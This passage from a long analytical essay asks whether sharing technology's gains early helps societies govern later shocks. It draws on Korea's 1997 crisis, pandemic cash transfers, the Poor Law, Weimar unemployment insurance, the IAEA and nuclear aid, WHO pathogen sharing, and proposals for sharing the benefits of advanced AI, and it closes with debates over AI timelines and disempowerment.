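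Rodrik's results support only part of the early-sharing claim. They make it more likely that a country with working courts, parliaments and elections copes better with a later shock, but he did not ask how countries came to have those institutions. He counts spending on social insurance among them, yet his main results rest on democracy and the quality of government, which a country may have acquired without sharing much.

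### East Asia and the crisis of 1997

Seven of the nine countries that kept growing after 1975 were in East and Southeast Asia. Campos and Root (1996), in *The Key to the Asian Miracle*, credit the region's rulers with making sure from the start that most people would share in growth, and with making that promise believable. *Rapid Economic Growth in East Asia* lists several ways growth was shared, including land reform in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, investment in schools, support for small firms, and cheap public housing in Hong Kong and Singapore. Welfare payments were seldom used.

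South Korea is the usual example of a country where sharing gains early helped it handle later change. Higher oil prices cost it more than they cost Turkey or Brazil, because trade was a larger part of its economy. Its government devalued the currency and tightened monetary policy in 1980, and growth resumed after one year of recession. Turkey borrowed abroad until the banks stopped lending, then adjusted late and at the expense of farmers and workers. Rodrik calls the Korean response swift and "somehow non-politicized". But generals had taken control of South Korea by 1980, and in May of that year soldiers killed many protesters in Gwangju. Workers may have accepted the losses because they were afraid to object. Koreans also share one language, which gives the country a low score on Rodrik's first index whatever its policies.

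The financial crisis of 1997 was a harder test, and by then South Korea was a democracy. Park's *The Labor Market Policy and Social Safety Net in Korea* (1999) reports that output per person fell from $10,307 to $6,823 in a year, though much of that reflects the fall in the Korean currency. Unemployment rose from under 3 per cent to 7 per cent. The safety net was thin, and K-Developedia's *From Postwar Relief to Social Protection* puts welfare spending in 1997 at 3.3 per cent of national income. Unemployment insurance had begun only in 1995 and covered only firms with 30 or more workers, so about one unemployed person in ten could claim.

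Officials quickly widened the scheme to firms with at least 10 workers in January 1998, at least 5 in March, and at least one in October. This is carry-over in the strict sense, since the government used an existing law and insurance fund for a much larger problem. The government also set up a commission of employers, unions and officials to agree on layoffs, which Korean workers had long resisted. In February 1998 the union leaders accepted a law permitting layoffs in return for more social protection, but members of the more militant union federation then voted the deal down.

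However, most of the Korean welfare state came after the shock. Yang's *The Rise of the Korean Welfare State and the Globalisation Debate* describes the rapid growth of public assistance and the four social insurance schemes from 1997. In 2000 the state took on a duty to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. Early sharing may still have helped, if land reform and schooling had already made Koreans more ready to bargain. But Indonesia belonged to the same fast-growing group of Asian economies, and in 1998 its output fell by about 13 per cent, riots killed around a thousand people, and President Suharto resigned after 32 years in power.

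### Paying people in 2020

The 2020 pandemic directly tested governments' ability to make payments, because governments everywhere suddenly needed to send money to people who could not work. *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (Gentilini, 2022) reports that 1.36 billion people, about one in six worldwide, received at least one payment.

India used existing systems to make emergency payments during its COVID-19 lockdown. Pulver (2020) reports that ten days after the lockdown began on 24 March, the government paid $6.50 each to 204 million women, through accounts it had opened under an earlier scheme to bring people into the banking system. It also paid $13 each to 35 million people already on its lists of poor pensioners, widows and disabled people. *Digital Technology in Social Assistance Transfers for COVID-19 Relief* finds that countries with identity systems, payment systems and social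 registers, which list households and their circumstances, generally paid emergency help faster than those without.

The advantage was smaller than India's case suggests. Governments took 26 days on average to reach new recipients and 18 days to raise payments to existing ones. The time needed to reach new people ranged from 2 to 119 days, so factors other than the starting point must have mattered a great deal. Gentilini found that programmes were faster if they already existed and used social registers, but that such systems were not always necessary or sufficient. Most of the payments came from new programmes, and many governments signed people up online.

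Some governments also paid people using records that had nothing to do with sharing. El Salvador paid $300 to 1.5 million households, picking those that used little electricity. Togo, which had no full register of its poor, checked informal workers against the voter roll and paid them through their mobile phones. If an electricity company's billing list can replace a welfare register, a country can pay people quickly without having shared gains earlier.

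Old schemes could also be hard to adapt to a new task. The United States has paid unemployment benefits since the 1930s, but in 2020 many states' computer systems could not calculate a payment that matched each person's lost wages. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, and many low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work.

CALP Network's *SPACE Drivers of Timely and Large-Scale Cash Responses to COVID-19*, a comparison of 53 low- and middle-income countries, warns that the date of the first payment is an imperfect measure of how quickly aid reaches people, because many, often the poorest, receive their money much later. Existing systems often missed people around the middle of the income scale, who were too well off for the poverty lists and had no unemployment insurance. A technology that replaced office workers would harm many people in this group.

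### The English Poor Law after 1834

The legal right to poor relief in England lasted more than two centuries, then shrank while the country was industrialising. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 put the system under commissioners in London, who grouped some 15,000 parishes into about 600 unions. The commissioners wanted able-bodied people to get help only inside workhouses, where life was meant to be worse than that of the poorest labourer outside. Spending on relief fell by about a third within three years.

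Recipients can defend an entitlement only if they have some power, and the people who depended on poor relief had little. The Reform Act of 1832 required the new town voters to have paid the poor rate, and it barred from voting anyone who had received relief in the previous twelve months. Parliament therefore answered to the people who paid for relief rather than those who received it.

The old system was also a poor fit for the new economy. A parish could support a few dozen farm labourers through a winter, but not easily a factory town when trade collapsed and thousands lost their wages in the same month. When the commissioners took the new law north in 1837, during a slump, crowds attacked local officials, and many northern unions kept paying relief to people in their own homes.

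Some of the Poor Law administration did take on new tasks. In 1837 the government began registering births, marriages and deaths, using the Poor Law unions as districts. From 1840 the unions' local boards also organised free smallpox vaccination. But these boards came from the 1834 reform, which aimed to spend less on the poor. A state can build capable offices while cutting benefits, so their existence doesn't prove that it shared gains generously.

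### Social insurance and the end of the Weimar Republic

Germany's social insurance survived better than any other early scheme. The health, accident and pension funds outlasted the empire, the First World War and the inflation of 1923. In 1927 the democratic Weimar Republic added unemployment insurance, funded by a contribution of 3 per cent of wages, split equally between employers and workers. Its planners had allowed for about 800,000 claimants, but unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932.

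The scheme then ran into the same difficulty as the imaginary country with unemployment insurance, as claims rose and contributions fell. In March 1930 the governing parties could not agree whether to raise contributions further or cut benefits, and their coalition, the last Weimar government with a majority in parliament, broke up. The insurance dispute triggered the break but was probably not its main cause, since the parties disagreed about much else and some people around the president wanted to govern without the socialists.

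The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. Between 1930 and 1932 real spending fell by 14 per cent at the national level and 8 per cent in the states. The government restricted unemployment benefits and for a time excluded nearly everyone under 21 from welfare. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932.

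Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, tested whether spending cuts and tax rises helped the Nazis gain votes. They compared up to 98 cities over the four elections from 1930 to 1933, allowing for unemployment and the state of the local economy. Where city spending was one standard deviation lower, the Nazi vote was about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher. Cities might have cut more because they were already in deeper trouble, so the researchers also used each city's earlier dependence on national grants to predict how hard the cuts would hit it. They studied tax rises separately in about a thousand districts, and compared neighbouring districts on either side of state borders. The link between austerity and the Nazi vote held in these checks. Unemployed people were more likely to turn to the Communists, while people slightly better off,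 who had more to lose from higher taxes and lower spending, seem to have favoured the Nazis.

The study measures total public spending, so it does not show how much of the effect came from insurance benefits. It does suggest that voters valued what the state had built. In a pamphlet of May 1932, the Nazis promised to do everything possible to maintain the social insurance system and accused the republic of driving it to collapse. Half a century of early sharing had made voters attached to the system, and opponents of democracy could appeal to that attachment.

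Britain had a similar dispute with a different result. In August 1931 the Labour government fell because ministers could not agree on a 10 per cent cut in unemployment benefit. The government that replaced it made the cut, and British democracy survived. Unemployment insurance can therefore set off a political crisis in a deep slump, but whether a democracy survives depends on many other factors.

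### Cutting benefits when factories close

Governments have also cut benefits during slower industrial change. Britain had paid a supplement linked to past earnings on top of basic unemployment benefit since 1966. It abolished the supplement in January 1982, the month unemployment passed three million, after losing well over a million factory jobs in three years. In 1981 the United States Congress sharply restricted Trade Adjustment Assistance while steel and car plants were laying people off. A later round of British cuts also came during slower industrial change, and it helped populist parties.

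The timing had a financial cause. An unemployment scheme costs little while few people use it, so cutting it then saves little. It becomes expensive when an industry collapses, just as tax revenue falls and ministers look for savings. The scheme is therefore most at risk when carry-over should begin. A government could reduce the risk by saving during good years, or by funding benefits from revenue that grows as jobs disappear, such as profits from the machines that replace workers.

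### Benefits that stand in the way

A benefit that is easy to abolish may not last, but one that is very hard to change can prevent a country from adapting. Rodrik gives the example of Brazil, where wages and many prices rose automatically with inflation. This indexation protects incomes and, in ordinary times, prevents a good deal of conflict. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, the country became poorer and somebody had to bear the loss. Indexation compensated each group by raising its wages or prices, which pushed up everyone else's costs. Inflation rose from 50 per cent a year to 100 per cent in 1979, 200 per cent in 1983 and over 2,000 per cent in 1990. Brazil did not restore stable prices until 1994.

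Indexation is only a loose parallel, because it was a rule about wages and prices and did not share the gains of any particular technology. The same thing could still happen with a dividend from AI profits if the law fixed the amount and the profits then moved to another country or another kind of firm.

South Korea changed its pension scheme before this could happen. Its national pension began in 1988 and paid a full pension only after a long period of contributions, so there were very few pensioners in 1999. The government cut the promised pension for someone with 40 years of contributions from 70 to 60 per cent of average earnings. K-Developedia attributes the reform's success partly to the small number of recipients and partly to the crisis, which had weakened resistance to reforms of every kind. A sharing scheme may be easiest to correct in its first decade, which is an argument for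 sharing early. But if a young scheme is easier to change, people also have less reason to rely on it.

Korea also extended privileges that began with a few. Compulsory health insurance started in 1977 with firms of 500 or more workers, reached firms with 300 in 1979, and covered the whole population by 1989. Workers at large firms did not prevent this. The state put new members in separate funds and merged the funds only later, so the first members did not see their own benefits shrink. The dockers in the thought experiment might have accepted such a change.

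Evidence can partly settle how much rigidity a country can tolerate. Gaviria and colleagues point out that checks on a government can protect people from arbitrary changes but can also lead to deadlock. In their data, countries with more checks recovered better from the shocks of the 1970s, so deadlock does not seem to have been the usual result.

### Capable states share more

States able to run a good insurance scheme are also likely to handle a crisis well for other reasons, which weakens all these histories as evidence that early sharing helps. Suppose there are 50 capable countries and 50 weak ones, and sharing has no effect. If 80% of the capable countries and 20% of the weak ones share early, and 70% of the capable countries and 30% of the weak ones cope with a later shock, then 31 of the 50 early sharers will cope, compared with 19 of the 50 others.

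| Countries | Shared early | Did not share early |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 40, of which 28 coped | 10, of which 7 coped |
| Weak | 10, of which 3 coped | 40, of which 12 coped |
| All | 50, of which 31 coped (62 per cent) | 50, of which 19 coped (38 per cent) |

The bottom row shows a 24-point gap in the chance of coping, but this doesn't show that sharing helped. The gap would disappear if historians compared only capable countries with each other, though nobody can measure a state's capability in 1880, for example, well enough to be sure of making that comparison correctly. Historians also know more about schemes that lasted, which makes early sharing look more durable than it was.

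A convincing test needs places that were alike at first, an early difference in sharing that arose for an arbitrary reason, and a later shock that hit them all. The randomised introduction of payment cards in Andhra Pradesh came close, but the state later extended the system to everyone, so researchers could not compare how well areas with and without the cards paid people in 2020.

The economists Sascha Becker, Katrin Boeckh, Christa Hainz and Ludger Woessmann compared people in Eastern Europe who live in the same country today but on different sides of the former Habsburg border. Those on the Habsburg side trusted the courts and the police more, almost a century after the empire collapsed. This is good evidence that the effects of an administration can outlast the state that created it. However, the empire was known for honest officials, not for sharing its wealth.

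The New Deal study comes closest to a full test, because some counties got more money for arbitrary reasons and all of them then went through the war. But the war began less than ten years after the spending, when many of the officials were still in their posts and the farmers who had received the cheques were still working the same land.

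## Sharing a technology between countries

The commitment problem is harder to solve between countries than within them. The American government could pay for the New Deal by taxing and borrowing across the country. No government can tax the whole world, so a state that shares a technology abroad does so by choice, and the recipients usually can't go to court to make it continue. The European Union's regional funds are a partial exception, since member states pay into a common budget.

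When countries share a technology, the claim that early sharing helps govern later change can be divided into two narrower ideas. Countries that benefit from a technology early might be readier to accept common rules for it later, and an agency that spreads the benefits might later be able to enforce limits. Nuclear technology is a good test of both ideas because the United States offered to share it only eight years after using it in war.

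### From Atoms for Peace to inspections

A 1946 law kept American nuclear knowledge secret even from allies. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave a speech to the United Nations that became known as "Atoms for Peace". He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Congress changed the law in 1954, and the United States soon agreed to help dozens of countries.

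The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Its task under its statute was to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. Its inspectors could check only what the agency itself had supplied, unless a country asked for more. But suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly, which brought them sales and political influence. So the agency's uranium bank handled little material, and its inspectors had almost nothing to inspect.

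Their work then grew in stages:

- In 1959 the agency supplied three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor, which gave it something to check.
- In 1961 its board approved the first general inspection rules, for small reactors only. During the 1960s the United States began handing over to the agency the inspections it had been doing itself in the countries it supplied.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to put all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection.
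- In 1978 the US Congress made such full inspection a condition of new nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that had no nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.
- In 1997, after discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors, the agency adopted an additional protocol that gives them wider access.

Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, all members promise to help each other with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

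This looks like carry-over, because when governments wanted a worldwide inspectorate in 1968, they already had an agency with legal powers, trained staff and members from both sides of the Cold War. But the agency's founders had given it inspection powers from the start, so it did not become an inspectorate by accident. States also built the chemical weapons inspectorate, which opened in 1997, without a benefit-sharing agency before it.

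Fear of nuclear war may explain why states accepted IAEA inspections better than gratitude for reactors does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states might otherwise have found the inspections costly or an intrusion on their sovereignty, but accepted them because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Sharing reactor technology probably made the agreement more attractive to countries that were forgoing nuclear weapons, but nobody knows how many would have refused without it.

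### Whether nuclear aid spread the bomb

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether this was part of a pattern in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely than others to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

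Other studies have found similar results, including one on IAEA aid. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If they are right, the agency's efforts to spread the benefits of nuclear technology undermined its work as an inspector.

It is hard to be sure the aid was the cause, because suppliers did not choose their customers at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that they shared nuclear technology mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening their allies. A country that needs a strong ally often has a dangerous neighbour, which is also a reason to want a bomb. A government that already wants a bomb also has reason to ask for reactors. Fuhrmann's comparison accounts for security threats, but no statistical measure fully captures how frightened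 a government is.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's own research stresses a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. Miller (2017) presents the fullest counter-evidence in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons, and those that did pursue them were not significantly more likely to succeed.

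Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that they also make a secret programme easier to detect, because foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies are watching, and make sanctions more painful, because a country that relies on imported fuel and parts has more to lose. Suppose a government values an undetected bomb at 100 and gets nothing but sanctions if others discover the programme. With invented numbers, its calculation might look like this:

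| Situation | Chance of detection | Cost of sanctions | Saving from civilian know-how | Expected gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign help | 30% | 100 | 0 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Help without inspection | 30% | 150 | 20 | 70 + 20 − 45 = 45 |
| Help with inspection | 60% | 150 | 20 | 40 + 20 − 90 = −30 |

In this example, help without inspection makes a weapons programme slightly more attractive, as Fuhrmann's results suggest, while help with inspection makes one not worth attempting. The two studies also measure different things. Fuhrmann counts cooperation agreements of every kind, many of which involved no power station, while Miller counts countries with power stations, which other governments watch most closely.

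Miller attributes these restraints largely to governments that feared the spread of the bomb and acted to prevent it, so sharing does not automatically produce them. The treaty's guarantee of access to peaceful technology can also give countries cover to build enrichment plants that could make material for a bomb, a strategy Miller says Iran used.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, although about 30 run nuclear power stations. The bargain may have kept the number low, or most governments may never have wanted a bomb. There is better evidence that sharing a dangerous technology is much safer with monitoring and penalties than without them.

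### Virus samples and vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on countries to send it samples of dangerous viruses, from which companies develop vaccines. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford.

WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to send samples promptly, and manufacturers that want them sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price. Together, manufacturers also pay about $28 million a year towards pandemic preparedness.

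The framework partly makes up for the lack of a world government. Although it is not a treaty, its contracts legally bind the companies, which cannot claim sovereignty as states can. It came only after a country withheld something valuable, much as nineteenth-century elites shared when the poor could threaten them.

The framework covered only influenza, so WHO had no such contracts when COVID-19 appeared. Rich countries ordered most of the early vaccine doses. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and many governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. The bans gave other countries a reason not to report future variants.

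WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers should, in a pandemic emergency, give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they are producing, and donate at least half of that. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a fifth would have been about 2.2 billion. COVAX, the international sharing scheme, delivered about 900 million that year.

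The agreement left the details of this exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the ninth round of talks, which ended on 13 November 2026, made progress on both access and benefits but did not produce a final text. Three more rounds are due in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

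The hardest dispute is over what a country gets in return for sharing its data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported after the July round that developed countries wanted to let companies use genetic sequences anonymously. Nobody can hold an anonymous user to a promise of vaccines. Even the scope was unsettled in September, when the draft still left open whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

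People agree to share more readily before they know who will gain. Negotiating before the next pandemic brings less of this advantage, because governments can already guess that the main vaccine makers will be in rich countries.

### Sharing AI across borders

Several proposals for AI are modelled on the nuclear bargain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering countries access to safe, powerful AI if they agree to rules such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that benefits could attract states not at the forefront of AI, although the main purpose of any treaty would be to reduce risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how governments could use control over computing power to help enforce such schemes.

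Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that countries could share.

| What is shared | Examples | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means of building AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Recipients can develop their own systems | Recipients may build dangerous systems |
| Use of finished AI | Cheaper subscriptions, openly released models | Help can arrive quickly | Many people lack electricity or internet access |
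| Money | Part of company profits or tax revenue | Recipients choose how to spend it | Donors have to give up money |

Sharing may be unnecessary if AI becomes cheap everywhere. In early 2025 most of the world could download free models that were close to the best available. But a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in every country, which added up to at least a fifth of average annual income in countries where that income was $1,145 or less.

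### Misuse and races

Inspectors can count a nuclear reactor's fuel rods, and its supplier can stop sending fuel, but a developer that releases an AI model openly cannot get the copies back. Anyone who has a copy can try to use it for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep the model on their own computers and let people use it over the internet, where they can monitor use and refuse dangerous requests. This is safer, but it leaves the recipient dependent on a foreign company that can cut off access at any time.

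Sharing capability could also speed up a race between countries. Suppose the first country to build a powerful AI wins a prize worth 100, and taking part costs 30. A lagging country with a 20 per cent chance of winning expects to lose 10, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises this chance to 40 per cent, the lagging country expects to gain 10 and joins the race. If the leader instead promises it 25 in money for staying out, it does better by staying out at either chance, provided it believes the promise. On this reasoning, sharing money is safer than sharing capability, but it depends more on trust.

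### Whether leading states would give

Rich countries have a poor record of sharing money abroad. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Countries may become less willing to share AI as it becomes more important to their security, and would then have the least incentive to share it when its benefits are largest.

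Nuclear history suggests that leading states will share some technology with some countries. Thousands of cooperation agreements show that suppliers would share when it served their strategy, and the rivalry between the United States and China gives both a similar reason to offer AI to possible allies. But this kind of sharing is narrow. A country that matters to both sides can use their rivalry to bargain, while one that matters to neither may get nothing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between members and everyone else, a criticism also made of the nuclear system.

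### Owning shares in AI companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) makes a proposal that requires much less generosity. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. They would sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

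Bostrom thinks rivals who own part of the company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He also expects existing property law to hold up better than a new institution designed in a hurry. To make the promise more credible, he suggests placing some of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the company's host country broke its word. This answer to the commitment problem is unusual because it gives the weaker parties a way to retaliate. He concedes that a financial stake is not yet enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

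Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than a national project. If the United States owned the technology and divided it equally among its citizens, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership would give a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the Gini coefficient doesn't capture what matters most to the poor. Someone in Malawi with no savings would own nothing in either case, although Bostrom points out that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

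A share is also different from a gift, because the buyer pays for it. If the market already expects AI companies to do very well, the price reflects that, and buyers make an unusual profit only if the companies do even better. Shares are more useful as insurance. A country whose export industries would suffer from AI could hold shares that would rise in value if that happened, but the poorest countries lack the money to buy them. Dennis and colleagues discuss a fund that could fill this gap, in which a public body or group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

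### Money without a voice

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which they think people probably also have. A sharing scheme could easily provide the material benefits without giving people that say.

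Under Bostrom's model, millions of people could receive dividends from a company without being able to change any of its decisions. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares, which might go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, carry 1,000 each. If a company issued 999 million ordinary shares and one million special ones, the special shares would make up 0.1 per cent of the total but have just over half of the votes.

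Accepting benefits can reduce a country's influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a state came to rely on foreign AI to run its public services, the supplier could threaten to withdraw it unless the state changed its policies. They recommend that poorer countries help design benefit-sharing schemes from the beginning. Indonesia had some influence over the influenza rules because WHO needed its virus samples. A country with nothing the AI companies need would have to negotiate without that advantage.

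## How far the argument applies to advanced AI

The fifth premise of the early-sharing claim is that advanced AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for their history to apply, and that it leaves enough time for sharing to take effect. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (March 2025) depends on both parts.

### Leicht's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Companies will build human-level AI within a few years. Superintelligence will follow after a gap that is probably best measured in years.
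2. Governments can influence how superintelligence develops, because the most advanced AI needs so much computing power and electricity that companies cannot easily hide it.
3. Governments cannot write good rules for it yet. Nobody knows enough about superintelligence, and politicians will not consider measures on the right scale until human-level AI is in wide use.
4. Human-level AI will meanwhile put many office workers out of work, set countries that have it against countries that lack it, and change society faster than officials can follow.
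5. Governments will therefore make their decisions about superintelligence in a damaged political setting, where reckless measures win support.
6. Easing the first disruption improves those later decisions, whatever the right decisions turn out to be.

Leicht wants governments, parties and unions to work out how to soften job losses. He wants countries to spread access to the best AI so that fewer countries feel threatened. He also wants governments to recruit people who understand the technology, which has little to do with sharing. He relies on the idea that sharing reduces conflict, and says little about sharing as a way to build offices or registers that a later government could use.

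The fifth step of the argument is the least secure. Leicht compares the political climate he fears with the upheaval of the mid-nineteenth century, when governments struggled to both support industry and prevent destitution. But frightened politicians also passed some of that century's most lasting reforms. Angry politics might lead governments to make worse decisions about superintelligence, or it might be the only kind of politics that makes them act.

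Leicht has since changed his view of the timing. In July 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that AI's effects on jobs would look normal before they looked existential, which makes it hard to develop policy in time. In January 2026 he predicted, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, that there would be a brief chance to make policy after that November's midterm elections, then political chaos once the presidential primaries began.

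By August, Leicht no longer thought it was worth waiting. In *Locked Down*, he argues that US security agencies are gaining control of the most advanced AI one emergency at a time, and that Congress should pass a minimal law soon, even if a later law would be better. This upsets the order of his original steps, because the government has begun to make decisions about very powerful AI before AI has put large numbers of people out of work.

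### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published six days after Leicht's essay, covers the case he sets aside, in which AI speeds up research so much that progress becomes explosive. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while Forethought estimates that AI's could grow at least 25-fold a year. If AI and people each did half the world's research, and over the next year human effort grew by 4 per cent and AI's grew 25-fold, the total would rise about thirteenfold. Forethought concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

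If advanced AI sped up technological change, people would not think or decide any faster. Forethought imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times faster, with the first atomic test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission and a Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Leaders would have the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes awake each day to respond to events.

Forethought then asks which problems can wait until superintelligent AI can help. A problem cannot wait if it arises before that help does, or if the chance to deal with it disappears early. Sharing wealth and power falls into the second group, because whoever is winning will lose the incentive to sign an agreement, and new institutions and treaties take years to negotiate. Leicht could leave some of the work until after human-level AI arrives, but on Forethought's assumptions a sharing agreement has to come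 before then.

Forethought also suggests that shared gains could improve later decisions in a way unrelated to calming conflict, because people tend to pay more for safety as they get richer. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 − 1/*c* to someone, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. That person would accept a risk of death of up to 11 per cent to double today's income, about 5 per cent to double it again, and less than 3 per cent for a third doubling. A society that grew rich before AI became catastrophically dangerous would therefore handle it more cautiously. Forethought does not say that the wealth has to be widely shared for this effect, but if only a few people became rich, most voters would have no new reason for caution.

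### How much time there is

The New Deal began eight years and nine months before the United States entered the Second World War, long enough for farmers and relief workers to receive help and later respond with loyalty. At ten times the pace, the technological change of those years would take about ten and a half months.

Dario Amodei reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those companies. The week his piece came out, Anthropic released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors, according to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

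Running AI has also become much cheaper. According to Forethought, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) when it came out in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the gap of years that Leicht describes could shrink to months.

Governments have managed some kinds of sharing within such a period:

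| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Paying new recipients of emergency aid in 2020 | 26 days on average |
| Extending South Korea's unemployment insurance to the smallest firms in 1998 | About nine months |
| Starting Germany's health insurance after the law of 1883 | 18 months |
| Agreeing how countries share vaccines and virus samples after the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 | More than 18 months, and still unfinished |

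In a year, a government can expand a scheme it already runs. It can also pass a new law, but the officials who carry it out will have barely learned their jobs, and few people will have had reason to trust them. If only months separate human-level AI from superintelligence, the early sharing that helps will mostly come through the insurance and tax systems that countries have now.

Weyl and colleagues agree that institutions have to adapt along with AI, and write that industrialisation, electrification and the internet each required decades of deliberate investment. In most of their examples, societies built institutions after trouble had started. American reformers created antitrust enforcement and independent regulators when trusts already dominated the economy, and 44 nations founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank after two world wars and a depression. These examples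 support building institutions, but they are weak evidence that societies usually build them in advance.

AI could take years to change the wider economy. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay of May 2026, reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists expected unemployment of only about 6 per cent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. AI companies might therefore automate their own research well before AI replaces many workers elsewhere. Decisions about superintelligence would then come before the mass job losses that Leicht wants to ease, when most voters were calm but paying little attention.

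### Whether people keep their leverage

Employers in the industrial age needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to do people's jobs would remove this need, and with it the incentive for states and companies to invest in ordinary people. The name refers to the resource curse, the theory that governments with oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they do not depend on their taxes.

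AI could take away workers' power to bargain for a share of the gains, because a strike might no longer reduce their employer's profit. Suppose 1,000 workers each produce £200 of output a day and earn £120. A strike costs their employer £80,000 a day in lost profit. If AI can do each job for £30 a day, the employer makes £170 per job during a strike instead of £80, so the strike raises profit by £90,000 a day.

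*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the reasoning to the state. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, so a government has to avoid angering the population they come from. Tax collection also depends on people's willingness to comply. If AI did most of the work of the economy, the army and the civil service, governments could manage without this cooperation.

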